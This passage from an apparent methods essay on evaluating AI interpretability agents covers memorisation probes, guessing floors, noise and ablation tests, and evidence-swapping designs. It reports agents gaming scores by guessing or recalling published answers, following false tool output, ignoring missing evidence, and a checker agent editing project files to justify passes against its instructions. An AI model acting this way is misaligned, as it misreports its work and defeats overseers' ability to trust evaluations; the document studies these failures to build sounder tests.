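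Anand reduces false alarms by comparing each model with models from other families, on the assumption that a text they all complete must be predictable. This would not work for IOI, because Claude and GPT-5 both name heads 9.6 and 9.9 as a result of having learned the published result, and comparing them would make real recall look like predictability. A better comparison would be a model whose training ended before the paper came out in 2022, although it would also be much weaker.

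Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose another kind of audit. They make several damaged versions of each test question by deleting parts, rewriting it and adding noise, then check whether the model does better with these versions combined than with the original. They interpret a consistent improvement as a sign that fragments of the question have triggered a memory. The combined versions might also help for reasons unrelated to memory, such as offering several phrasings of a confusing question. The method also compares average scores over many questions (they used 100), and six circuits are too few for that.

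The closed-book probe works better for a handful of short findings because it tests arbitrary details, such as head numbers. A model can't predict these from the question, and the evaluator can calculate how often a guesser would get them right. The completion test is still useful when the answer key contains long descriptions. For these, Anand's results suggest giving the model no more than 60% of the text, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, and accepting only exact matches.

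### What a clean result leaves open

A model may fail a closed-book probe even though it has memorised the answer, most simply by refusing to respond. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5 in their study, but it declined the biology tasks. Its refusal is not evidence either way about whether it had memorised the tools, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

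The probe question may also be flawed. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Entity Tracking circuit, they didn't name the target model, LLaMA-7B, and they asked how the circuit predicts "the correct indirect object", a phrase left over from the IOI prompt. Claude replied in every run that it didn't recognise the circuit, and the possible mechanism it sketched covered layers 0 to 11, although the published circuit extends to layer 29. Claude may well not have known the paper, but its answers to a flawed question are weak evidence of that.

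The agent's opening prompt is much more detailed than a general question, and some of that detail could trigger recall when a general question would not. To test this, the evaluator can send the same prompt without the measurements and ask what the component does. The test is informative for heads where the obvious guess is wrong. If a model with no data answers that head 10.7 works against the right name, the answer probably comes from memory of the paper.

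Later training can also hide recall. Anand tested a model that its developers had made by further training a Qwen mathematics model. Earlier researchers had found that, given the first 60% of each benchmark problem, the original model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. The further-trained model completed 2.6%. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may have lost only the ability to recite the problems while still benefiting from having seen them. Anand does not claim that the test missed anything, but he recommends treating every negative result as weak evidence.

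A result showing no sign of memorisation applies only to the model tested. The appendix that Haklay and colleagues published in March 2026 prints all six answer keys, with every component and a description of every group. A model trained on that appendix could list the Entity Tracking heads from memory even if Claude Opus 4.1 did not. Evaluators who reuse these circuits therefore need to repeat the probe for each new model and each new judge.

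## Measuring how far guessing gets

A model can fail the closed-book probe and still do well as an interpretability agent, because many circuits do roughly what anyone would expect. In every run, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it didn't recognise the Entity Tracking circuit, but it often went on to describe something close to it. Evaluators can't stop an agent from guessing, but they can work out the score it can reach without any evidence from inside the target model. This score is the guessing floor.

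### A good guess at an unfamiliar circuit

Haklay and colleagues gave Claude one example of the task, which listed objects and their boxes ("The flower is in Box U, the disk is in Box K") and ended with "Box Z contains the". Claude named no heads, but it sketched in four steps how such a circuit "would need to function".

| Claude's guess | Closest group in the published circuit |
|---|---|
| Early heads link each object to the box in the same clause | Structure readers, which gather information about each box from the text describing it |
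| Middle heads copy the object onto the box's name, for later use | None |
| Heads recognise "Box Z" as the query and look for its earlier mention | Position detectors, which find where the right object is, and position transmitters, which pass that on |
| Late heads attend from the last token to the matching clause and copy the object | Value fetchers, which attend to the right object and copy it |

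Claude's version of the last step is almost exactly right. Its main error is having middle heads move the object itself before then. The published circuit instead works out where the right object is in the list, passes that position forward, and moves the object only at the end. Both procedures give the same answer on every prompt, so an experimenter couldn't tell them apart by reading examples, but could by patching in activations from a prompt with different objects in the same places.

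The error would lower the scores very little, because 40 of the 61 heads in the answer key are value fetchers. An agent that described every head as "copies the object in the queried box to the end" would score 0.66. It could do better by using the layer number. If it gave that description only for heads in the second half of the model's 32 layers, and "finds the position of the queried box" for the rest, it would be right about 48 heads and score 0.79, provided the judge matched the second description to the position detectors.

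A guesser can even outscore an agent that measures carefully. The answer key lists head 24.5 as a value fetcher, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 500 examples, the head attended most to the correct object in only 17% of them. An agent that guesses the listed role gets credit for this head, while one that accurately reports its measurements might not.

Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks may make guessing easier. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours at this level of detail, so there aren't many plausible hypotheses to choose from.

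### Working out the floor from the answer key

An evaluator can calculate several floors before running any agent. The floors in this table are calculated from the group sizes in the answer keys, and Haklay and colleagues don't report them.

| Task | Judge picks a description at random | Every component gets the largest group's role | Grouping by type or token position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
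| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Greater-than | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Acronyms | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Colored objects | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Entity tracking | 0.25 | 0.66 | at least 0.66 |

The random-judge column gives the expected accuracy when explanations are so vague that the judge can only guess. With $m$ descriptions, the judge picks the right one with probability $1/m$, whatever the sizes of the groups. The next column gives the share of components in the largest group. Both columns apply to component functionality accuracy, which scores what the agent says about each component.

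In four of the six circuits (all except greater-than and IOI in GPT-2 small), the largest group is the one that copies the answer to the end. Most people would guess that role first, even though a guesser doesn't, in principle, know which group is largest.

The last column applies to component assignment accuracy, which scores only how the agent groups the components. Greater-than is the extreme case, because its four MLP layers form one published group and the eight heads form the other, so sorting the components by type gives a perfect score. The descriptions are nearly as easy to guess. An MLP layer can't move information between tokens, so the heads must bring the start year to the end of the sentence, which leaves the MLP layers to do the comparison. The agent even has instructions to form its first hypotheses from the component's type. The agent could get full marks on all three scores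 without learning anything about GPT-2 small.

For IOI, the giveaway is the token position. Haklay and colleagues tell the agent which position to study for each head, and they cluster the heads at each position separately. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues published, the heads act at three positions:

- just after the first "John": two previous-token heads;
- at the second "John": three duplicate-token heads and four induction heads;
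- at the final "to": four S-inhibition heads, three name movers and two negative name movers.

Suppose an agent puts all the heads at each position into one cluster. Each cluster can pair with only one published group, so the agent can get at most 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 of the 18 heads right, a score of 0.56. If it also splits each cluster into an earlier and a later half by layer, it gets 13 to 15 heads right, a score of 0.72 to 0.83, depending on which half takes the middle head when the number is odd. The agent's prompt contains the information needed to do this.

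The other entries in this column use the same method. They depend on the assumptions that heads in Pythia-160M act at the same positions as their counterparts in GPT-2 small, and that some acronym heads act on the words and the others on the acronym's letters.

### Correcting a score for guessing

Once the floor is known, the evaluator can estimate how much of a score lies above it. Suppose an agent really works out a fraction $k$ of the components and guesses the rest, and that its guesses are right at the floor rate $f$. Its score is then $s = k + (1-k)f$, which rearranges to

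$$k = \frac{s - f}{1 - f}.$$

This is the usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. A score at the floor becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

The choice of floor matters on AgenticInterpBench, the set of 84 small trained transformers on which Khan and colleagues tested their agent HyVE. The agent gives each of 163 components one of five role tags. Of these components, 72 are mappers, which transform the information at each position separately, so tagging every component as a mapper scores 72/163 = 0.44. HyVE's best tag accuracy was 0.79, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives a corrected score of (0.79 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.62.

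But 0.44 is too low a floor, because each tag belongs to only one type of component. Mappers, combiners and indicators are always MLP layers, while aggregators and routers are always attention heads. This is fairly obvious from the definitions. An aggregator, for example, summarises information from several positions, which only a head can do. A guesser who tags every MLP layer as a mapper and every head as an aggregator gets 72 + 32 = 104 components right, or 0.64. With that as the floor, Claude's corrected score falls to 0.42.

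| Model driving HyVE | Tag accuracy | Corrected for the largest group (0.44) | Corrected for component type (0.64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Qwen looks slightly weaker than the others on the uncorrected scores. After the stricter correction, its score falls almost to zero, which fits its poor score of 0.25 for describing what the components do.

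The correction also makes a small drop in accuracy look larger. When Khan and colleagues removed the step in which HyVE observes a component before forming a hypothesis, Claude's tag accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.72, but its corrected score fell from 0.42 to 0.23. GPT-5.4's tag accuracy fell to 0.66, only two points above the type rule's.

The formula assumes that the agent's guesses on the components it hasn't worked out are right as often as the floor implies. If the agent also uses the task examples, it will guess better than a rule based on type, and the correction will leave it with too much credit. The correction will take away too much if the agent mostly solves the components that were easy to guess, because the ones left over will be harder. The result is therefore a rough estimate of the fraction of components that the agent understood.

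Correcting a score also magnifies its random error, by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. For 163 components and a score of 0.79, the standard error is about 0.03 if the components are independent. Correcting for a floor of 0.64 raises it to 0.09, so the 95% interval around the corrected score of 0.42 runs from about 0.25 to 0.59. For a circuit with 18 components, the interval would be too wide to be much use. When the floor is 1, as it is for grouping the greater-than components, the formula would divide by zero, and no score on that test can be evidence that the agent analysed anything.

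### Baselines without evidence

Arithmetic on the answer key gives only the simplest floors. To find out what a capable model can guess, the evaluator has to let one try. It makes sense to run several baselines, and these are listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Give every component the role of the largest group in the key.
2. Apply a fixed rule based on the component's type, layer and token position. The evaluator should write the rule before looking at the key, or it will be easy to tune it to the answers.
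3. Give the agent's underlying model a description of the task, along with the component's type, layer and position, and ask it what the component does.
4. Replace the description with the input-output examples that the agent would receive, but leave out all measurements.

Examples are often more useful to a guesser than a description. A model can usually work out the task from examples, and the examples show which tokens matter and where they appear in the prompt. This won't hold for every task, so the evaluator should run a baseline with each and take the highest score from any baseline as the floor.

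On AgenticInterpBench, HyVE has to infer the overall task from five input-output examples and its findings about the components, and it is instructed to prioritise the examples if the two conflict. Its task accuracy of 0.83 with Gemini may therefore depend heavily on the examples. Khan and colleagues removed the observation and testing steps in turn, but HyVE kept the examples both times, so neither comparison shows how accurate HyVE would be with the examples alone.

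Like the one-shot baseline, these baselines should get as many attempts as the agent, and the same judge must score them. The examples-only baseline can use almost the same prompt as the one suggested earlier for testing recall, but here the evaluator scores the replies for every component.

On a famous circuit, the language-model baselines will measure memory and guessing together. Claude can place 16 of the 18 IOI heads from memory, so it would do very well without taking any measurements. The correction doesn't need to separate the two, since neither counts as analysis. An evaluator who wants to measure guessing alone can use a circuit published after the model's training ended, or leave out the target model's name and the head numbers.

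### Rating test cases for guessability

A reviewer can also look for guessing in the test cases and transcripts. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) audited tests of AI agents and graded guessing on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The task or the range of possible answers makes a correct guess extremely unlikely |
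| 1 | A guess could succeed in principle, but not realistically |
| 2 | There are so few possible answers that random or partly informed guesses would pass at a meaningful rate |
| 3 | The agent clearly guesses or infers the answer instead of doing the task, and this is enough to get it |

One agent had to say which country had the highest value in a plot. It couldn't read the plot, noticed that the dataset contained only two countries, and guessed Colombia. The audit found similar problems in CORE-Bench, which has agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Some questions asked for the label or colour of a line, and agents sometimes guessed a p-value of "<0.05" because papers often report that value.

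On this scale, the greater-than circuit would score at least 2, because the judge has only two descriptions to choose from. A score of 3 is harder to establish because the agent has to reveal the guess, which its instructions discourage it from doing.

The scale also combines two questions: how small the range of answers is, and whether the agent guessed. Mohl and colleagues noticed that this confused the language models they used as scanners to grade transcripts. An evaluator of interpretability agents would do better to record the two separately, because the range of answers is a property of the test case, while an agent may guess in one run and not in another.

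The scanners' accuracy at detecting guessing depended on the model. GPT-5.4 flagged 93% of the transcripts that human graders had rated 2 or 3, and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 44%, and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. These estimates come from 79 human-checked transcripts, 19 of which had a real problem. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have inflated their agreement with the scanners.

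Finding no guesses in a small sample is also weak evidence that guessing is rare. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if readers catch 80% of cases, they need to read about 75 transcripts without finding a problem to be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. Three runs over the 18 IOI heads produce only 54.

Mohl and colleagues also suggest combining scanners with agents that deliberately try to cheat. For interpretability, an evaluator could tell an agent to score as high as it can without running any experiments, and perhaps show it a few answer keys from other circuits. This would probably be the strongest baseline, because the agent would be trying to exploit the scoring rather than just answer a question.

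### Lowering the floor

The easiest improvement is to calculate accuracy within each group and then average over the groups. Giving the same answer for every component then scores exactly $1/m$, which lowers the floor for Entity Tracking from 0.66 to 0.25. The type rule on AgenticInterpBench drops from 0.64 to 0.40, because it gets two of the five tags completely right and the other three completely wrong. However, small groups count for more under this averaging. Four of the seven groups in the Pythia key contain a single head, so a mistake on any one of those heads would lower the score by $1/7$. The averaging also doesn't help with greater-than, where the type rule gets both groups right.

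Adding candidate roles makes a lucky match less likely. An evaluator could add eight plausible but false descriptions to the four for Entity Tracking, which would lower the random-judge floor from 0.25 to 0.08. Someone would have to write the extra descriptions and check that none is true of a component. Finer distinctions between roles also make the judge more likely to reject a good explanation. In the Pythia key, one group of heads lowers the scores of the names it attends to, and another reduces the model's confidence in the correct name. The judge could match an agent's accurate description of a head in one group to the other group.

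An agent that is given only the circuit never has to consider that a head might do nothing for the task. Adding decoys, components that have no role in the circuit, helps with this. If the evaluator added 12 decoys to the 12 greater-than components, with the same mix of heads and MLP layers, the type rule would explain only half of the 24 correctly. Adding more than 12 decoys wouldn't help, because an agent could then score above 0.5 by answering "no role" every time.

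Khan and colleagues tried something close to this with the circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. They kept some components that looked important under the logit lens but had little causal effect. Claude and GPT-5.4 generally recognised these as redundant. Gemini 3.1 Pro often took the logit-lens readings as evidence of a causal role, and human raters judged seven of its ten explanations wrong and only one fully correct. Gemini had written the best-rated explanations on the 84 small transformers, so those cases had not exposed this weakness. This result comes from only one circuit, but it suggests that decoys can help identify agents that infer a component's role from what it appears to do.

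Good decoys take a lot of work, because the evaluator has to show that each one does nothing. Khan and colleagues did this with interventions designed for each component. Even then, a decoy may turn out to be a backup component.

An evaluator can also look for tasks where the obvious algorithm is wrong. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are an example, but they are only two heads out of 18. One way to find more is to run the no-evidence baselines on many candidate components and keep those that the baselines get wrong. This also selects for mistakes in the answer key, since a sensible guess won't match a wrong answer, so the evaluator would have to recheck every case it keeps. The remaining cases would also be unusual, so an agent's score on them wouldn't predict how well it explains ordinary components. And if developers learned that the obvious answer was always wrong, they could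 build an agent that avoids it.

Pairing the cases avoids this last problem. The evaluator finds or trains two target models that do the same task by different methods, and asks the agent the same questions about both. An agent that sees only the task has no reason to answer differently for the two models. If it gives the same answer both times, it can be right at most once, so its score can't exceed 0.5. This is the most demanding of these changes, because the evaluator must know how both models work, and there are very few such pairs among published circuits.

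## Testing whether the explanation depends on the experiments

A score above the guessing floor suggests that an agent used its measurements, but it doesn't show which explanations came from them. An evaluator can test an explanation by changing the results the agent sees and checking whether the explanation changes.

### Scrambling the results

Haklay and colleagues did this by adding noise to the output of every tool. Each tool returns a list of numbers: an attention weight for each token, a logit-lens probability for each vocabulary entry, or the change in each token's probability after patching. They shuffled the list at random, so that the same numbers appeared against the wrong tokens, and mixed the two versions:

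$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{permuted}.$$

The agent receives the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. Haklay and colleagues ran the agent and the one-shot system at seven noise levels (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1). They repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed the example prompts and the shuffles. They used only the IOI task and scored explanations by component functionality accuracy.

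For both systems, accuracy barely moved up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and fell sharply above it.

It may seem odd that results made up of 70% noise did so little harm, but a strong signal survives this kind of mixing. In one prompt, head 9.9 put a weight of 0.87 on "Ryan", the recipient. Suppose the prompt has 14 tokens and the other 13 get 0.01 each. The shuffle will usually move the 0.87 to some other token, such as "the", and the agent then sees these weights:

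| $\alpha$ | "Ryan" | The token that receives the shuffled 0.87 | Each remaining token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

With a single prompt at $\alpha = 0.7$, the agent would probably pick the wrong token, but it starts with results for ten prompts. If each result is shuffled separately, the false peak lands on a different word each time, while the recipient always gets at least 0.27. Averaged over many prompts, the recipient's weight is $(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.87 + \alpha/14$, or 0.31, compared with about 0.05 for any other position. At $\alpha = 1$, every position averages 0.07, so the recipient no longer stands out.

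The logit lens is even more robust, because its false peak lands on one of about 50,000 vocabulary entries and will hardly ever be a name from the sentence. The recipient's name would be the only sensible word near the top of the list.

Haklay and colleagues suggest that the flat stretch may have occurred because the systems relied on memory or because they recovered the original pattern despite the noise. The arithmetic makes recovery plausible, at least for heads with a signal as clear as that of 9.9, but it doesn't rule out reliance on memory.

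### What the fall in accuracy rules out

If an agent ignored its results and recited the paper, its accuracy would be the same at every noise level. Accuracy fell at noise levels above 0.7, which rules out pure recall.

A drop in accuracy when the results are shuffled doesn't rule out recall that the true results prompt or confirm. Suppose an agent half-remembers that some late heads in the IOI circuit move names. It sees the true results for head 9.9, finds that they fit, and reports the published role. Given shuffled results, it finds that they don't fit and reports something else. Its accuracy would fall just as it would for an agent that had never come across the IOI paper.

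An agent might also describe the shuffled patterns despite remembering the right answer, because its instructions tell it to rely only on experimental results. Agents in other fields do defer to false results. *When Tools Lie* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the tool results given to mathematical agents with plausible but false ones. Both Claude models tested had 100% accuracy on clean problems. With false results, accuracy was 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet.

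*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) suggests a way to measure this deference. Its override rate is the share of cases in which the agent adopts false tool content, counting only questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. An evaluator could calculate the same rate for the heads that a model places correctly in the closed-book probe. For Claude Opus 4.1, those would be 16 of the 18 heads in the IOI key. If the agent often explained these heads wrongly at $\alpha = 1$, its drop in accuracy would show that it trusted its tools, but would be little evidence of whether it had needed them.

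Two additions would make the noise experiment more informative. The first is a run with no results, which would measure how accurate the agent is from memory and guessing alone. Shuffled results could push accuracy below that level, because they can mislead the agent as well as deprive it of information. The second addition is a circuit that the model can't know, with signals about as clear as those in IOI. If the agent stayed accurate at higher noise levels on IOI than on the unfamiliar circuit, memory would be the most likely reason.

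The experiment is also too small to detect a gradual decline. Each data point comes from three runs over 18 heads, or 54 explanations. At an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.06 even if the explanations were independent, so a drop of a few percentage points when $\alpha$ is below 0.7 could easily go unnoticed.

### Removing a stage of the agent's work

An alternative to corrupting the results is to stop the agent from collecting some of them. Khan and colleagues did this with HyVE, whose fixed workflow makes it easy to remove one stage at a time.

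For each component, HyVE plans what to observe, writes and runs code, and summarises what it found. It then proposes a hypothesis and designs a causal test, such as patching the component. If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, HyVE is supposed to reject the hypothesis and propose another. It can try three hypotheses per component, and if it rejects all three, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

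One example comes from the Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, A + B + C. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that head 16.1 attends mainly to C. It proposed that this is the main head carrying C to the end of the prompt and predicted that disabling it would reduce accuracy. Disabling it made no difference. HyVE then proposed that 16.1 is a backup that matters only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 are disabled. Disabling all three heads lowered accuracy more than disabling only 15.3 and 15.31. The attention pattern alone would have led to the first, wrong explanation. HyVE is also unlikely to have recalled the explanation from memory, because the paper on this circuit appeared after Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported training cutoff.

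Khan and colleagues removed either the observation stage or the testing stage on all 84 circuits in AgenticInterpBench.

| Model driving HyVE | Task accuracy: full | No observation | No testing | Tag accuracy: full | No observation | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
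| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Claude and Gemini clearly used what they measured. Claude's task accuracy fell by 18 points without observation, the largest drop, equivalent to about 15 of the 84 tasks. Gemini's fell by 10 points without observation and 14 without testing.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen lose only one to four points of task accuracy, or at most about three tasks, and some of that could be chance. When Khan and colleagues ran HyVE three times on 31 of the tasks, the standard deviation of task accuracy was 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude. The variation should be smaller over 84 tasks, but a drop of one or two points would still mean very little.

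A small drop, if real, could have several causes. The agent may have reached its answer from the task examples, in which case neither stage contributed much. The remaining stage may also have made up for the missing one, since an agent that skips observation still learns something from its tests. GPT-5.4's code failed about half the time, which could also explain a small drop, because removing a stage often removed an experiment that would have failed anyway.

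To tell these apart, an evaluator would have to remove both stages at once and check the transcripts to see how often each stage produced a usable result. If accuracy hardly fell with both stages removed, the score would be poor evidence of analysis, however many experiments the full agent ran.

Khan and colleagues treat the version without testing only as a diagnostic. In their view, even a correct first guess needs causal support before anyone accepts it as a mechanistic explanation. If an ablation shows that a stage adds little to the score, the agent may still need that stage.

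### Grading the investigation

Claude Code was free to skip stages, and in the comparison described earlier it ran a causal experiment on only 15 of the 31 circuits. It still matched HyVE's task accuracy, although only 69% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 94% for HyVE. With so few circuits, there could be a real difference of ten points despite the tie, but if the score depended heavily on causal evidence, the two results should have differed.

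An evaluator has to grade the investigation itself to see the difference. Khan and colleagues checked whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, whether the planned test could have refuted it, and whether the code ran. People rated the hypotheses and plans for 17 components from 0 to 2, while the code results cover the full benchmark.

| Model driving HyVE | Hypothesis follows from observations | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code runs without error |
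|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The three stronger models almost always proposed explanations that their observations supported, while Qwen tended to add unsupported details. For example, in a circuit that detects spam keywords, a model observed that a few neurons dominated an MLP layer's output. It then proposed that the layer combined information from earlier tokens, although nothing in that observation suggested this.

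Tests were the weaker part of the process. In a circuit that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", HyVE claimed that one head attends mostly to the "x" tokens, but the head actually attends equally to all previous tokens. One of HyVE's plans was to disable the head and see whether the output changed. That would show that the head matters, but the output would change under either account of its attention. A better test would have compared the head's attention on "x" tokens with its attention on other tokens. Evaluators can judge a plan by asking what result would have made the agent give up its hypothesis.

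These ratings are less reliable than grades for finished explanations. Two people rated the plans without knowing which model had written them, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.37. A single rater, one of the paper's authors, rated the hypotheses. Khan and colleagues left plan quality out of the benchmark's official scores for this reason. It is much easier to check whether code ran, but working code can still carry out a useless test.

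Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found far worse habits in agents working on eight scientific problems, mostly in chemistry and materials science. They ran agents more than 25,000 times, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. In 68% of transcripts, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but never designed an experiment to test it. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

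The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the ratings of 1.94 out of 2. HyVE has to write a hypothesis directly after its observation, so the evidence is hard to overlook. Ríos-García and colleagues looked at whole transcripts of long investigations, in which an agent has many opportunities to ignore evidence. They also tested older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Their figures shouldn't be applied to current interpretability agents, but an evaluator can still use their labels to mark each result in a transcript that the agent never used and each claim it never tested.

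### Running the experiments again

A transcript can look good even if the numbers in it are wrong. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code that examines a project's plan, code, data and report, and runs the code itself. It goes through a pass-or-fail checklist in three areas:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the effects are large enough to support the claims.
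- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, does what the report describes, and gives the same results again.
- **Generalisability:** whether the findings hold on another model, new data or a related task.

To check reproducibility, a fresh session repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the reported conclusion or work backwards from it. Another agent then compares the two sets of results and looks for signs that the repeat relied on outside sources or memory. An item passes only if it passes in all three runs of the evaluation.

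The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects: ten replications by an agent, ten open-ended investigations by an agent, and ten published human projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

When MechEvalAgent replicated the agent's experiment on the acronym circuit, it got a correlation of 0.72 between the circuit's output and the full model's. The agent had reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset, as instructed, while the agent's code used only the first 20 examples. The agent didn't mention this in its report, and the human reviewer missed it. The error made the circuit look worse than it was, so a grader looking for inflated results would probably have missed it too.

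MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more. It usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project, while people averaged 2.2 hours. When it had only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. This is lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss on pass-or-fail items, because the restricted versions failed too many items.

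The human benchmark was fairly limited. Only one person reviewed each project, and all three reviewers had helped write the paper. They also rated MechEvalAgent's findings, so nobody independent confirmed the 51 extra failures. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its file access and tracked every change. Anyone who uses an agent as a checker should probably do the same and give it a read-only copy.

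Checks like these can catch invented experiments and conclusions that contradict the data, as in the IOI replication described earlier. They work less well against an agent that remembers the right answer and then runs competent experiments to confirm it, because its code would run, its results would be reproducible, and its conclusion would match them.

### Swapping the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no grader can tell from a single run whether an agent's explanation depends on its experiments. For any run, there could be two agents that take the same steps and give the same answers on the original data, but respond differently if the data change. A grader that sees only the transcript of the original run has to give both the same score.

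Zhang and Li took 18 questions about single-cell biology from an existing benchmark and made several versions of the data for each one. In one version, they removed the evidence for the answer. In another, they reversed it so that it supported a different answer, for instance by moving a gene's activity to another cell type. They also made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering the cells, to check that answers stayed the same. For every version, they recalculated a statistic chosen in advance to confirm which answer the data supported.

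Their main score counts an answer only if it responds properly to both kinds of change. Write $a(E)$ for the agent's answer on data $E$, $c^*$ for the original correct answer and $c'$ for the answer that the reversed data support. Then

$$\text{evidence-grounded accuracy} = \Pr\big[a(E)=c^* \text{ and } R \text{ and } a(E_{\text{reversed}})=c'\big],$$

where $R$ means that, with the evidence removed, the agent either changed its answer or said that the data couldn't support one.

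The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies a type of blood-vessel cell after Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and got full marks.

Names seem to have triggered much of this. On ten questions about genes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names, and in 93% when Zhang and Li hid them.

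Head numbers could have the same effect on an interpretability agent. The test proposed here applies the idea to circuits, and nobody appears to have published such a test for interpretability agents.

The cleanest version uses two heads in the same layer. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference to the result. An evaluator can therefore exchange two heads' weights and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 are a good pair. Both act at the final "to" and attend to the recipient's name, but 10.0 raises that name's probability and 10.7 lowers it. After the exchange, an agent's answers would depend on where it got them:

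| Source of the explanation | Head now numbered 10.0 | Head now numbered 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Lowers the name's probability | Raises it |
| Memory of the published circuit | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Informed guess | Raises it | Raises it |

Each source gives a different pair of answers, so testing both heads can tell the sources apart, which testing a single head can't. A guesser can't use the layer, component type or token position to distinguish the two heads, because they share all three. Results for Claude Opus 4.1 might be harder to interpret, since its closed-book reply left out head 10.7. An agent with the same gap might recall the role of 10.0 and guess the role of 10.7, which would look like guessing on both.

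This is the only pair of heads in the IOI key for GPT-2 small that have different roles in the same layer. To test other heads, the evaluator can alter the tools instead, so that a request for head 9.9 returns results for head 7.3. The agent then sees real, consistent measurements under the wrong head number, unlike the shuffled results in the noise experiment. This only works if the agent has to use the evaluator's tools. HyVE writes its own code, so it could examine the real head 9.9 directly.

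A simpler variant is to randomly renumber the heads within each layer and compare the agent's accuracy before and after. The target model still does the task in the same way, so a clear fall in accuracy would suggest that the agent was relying on the published head numbers.

One of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from an old file name inside a compressed file, so the evaluator should remove the original head numbers from saved results and metadata. The evaluator must also change the answer key to match the swapped evidence, or an agent that follows its measurements will score zero. Before any swap, the evaluator needs to check the key itself, because four of the 22 biology questions that Zhang and Li could check against the data had an official answer that the data didn't support.

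Explanations also vary from run to run, so a different explanation after the swap doesn't by itself show that the explanation depends on the experiments. The evaluator should repeat the unaltered test several times and see whether the swap changes the explanations more than repetition does.

An agent that passes may still have used what it remembers of the paper. It could find that a head lowers the probability of the correct name, recall that the IOI circuit contains negative name movers, and identify the head as one despite its unfamiliar number. Its explanation would depend on the evidence, but it might not have thought of that role without having read about it. Finding out whether it could requires testing it on a circuit whose roles aren't in the literature.

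## Building test cases whose answers are not in the literature

To grade an explanation, an evaluator has to know the right answer, and for a natural circuit that answer has usually been published. To avoid testing the agent on an answer it may have memorised, the evaluator can train a known answer into a model, or use a natural circuit that researchers explained only after the agent's underlying model had finished training.

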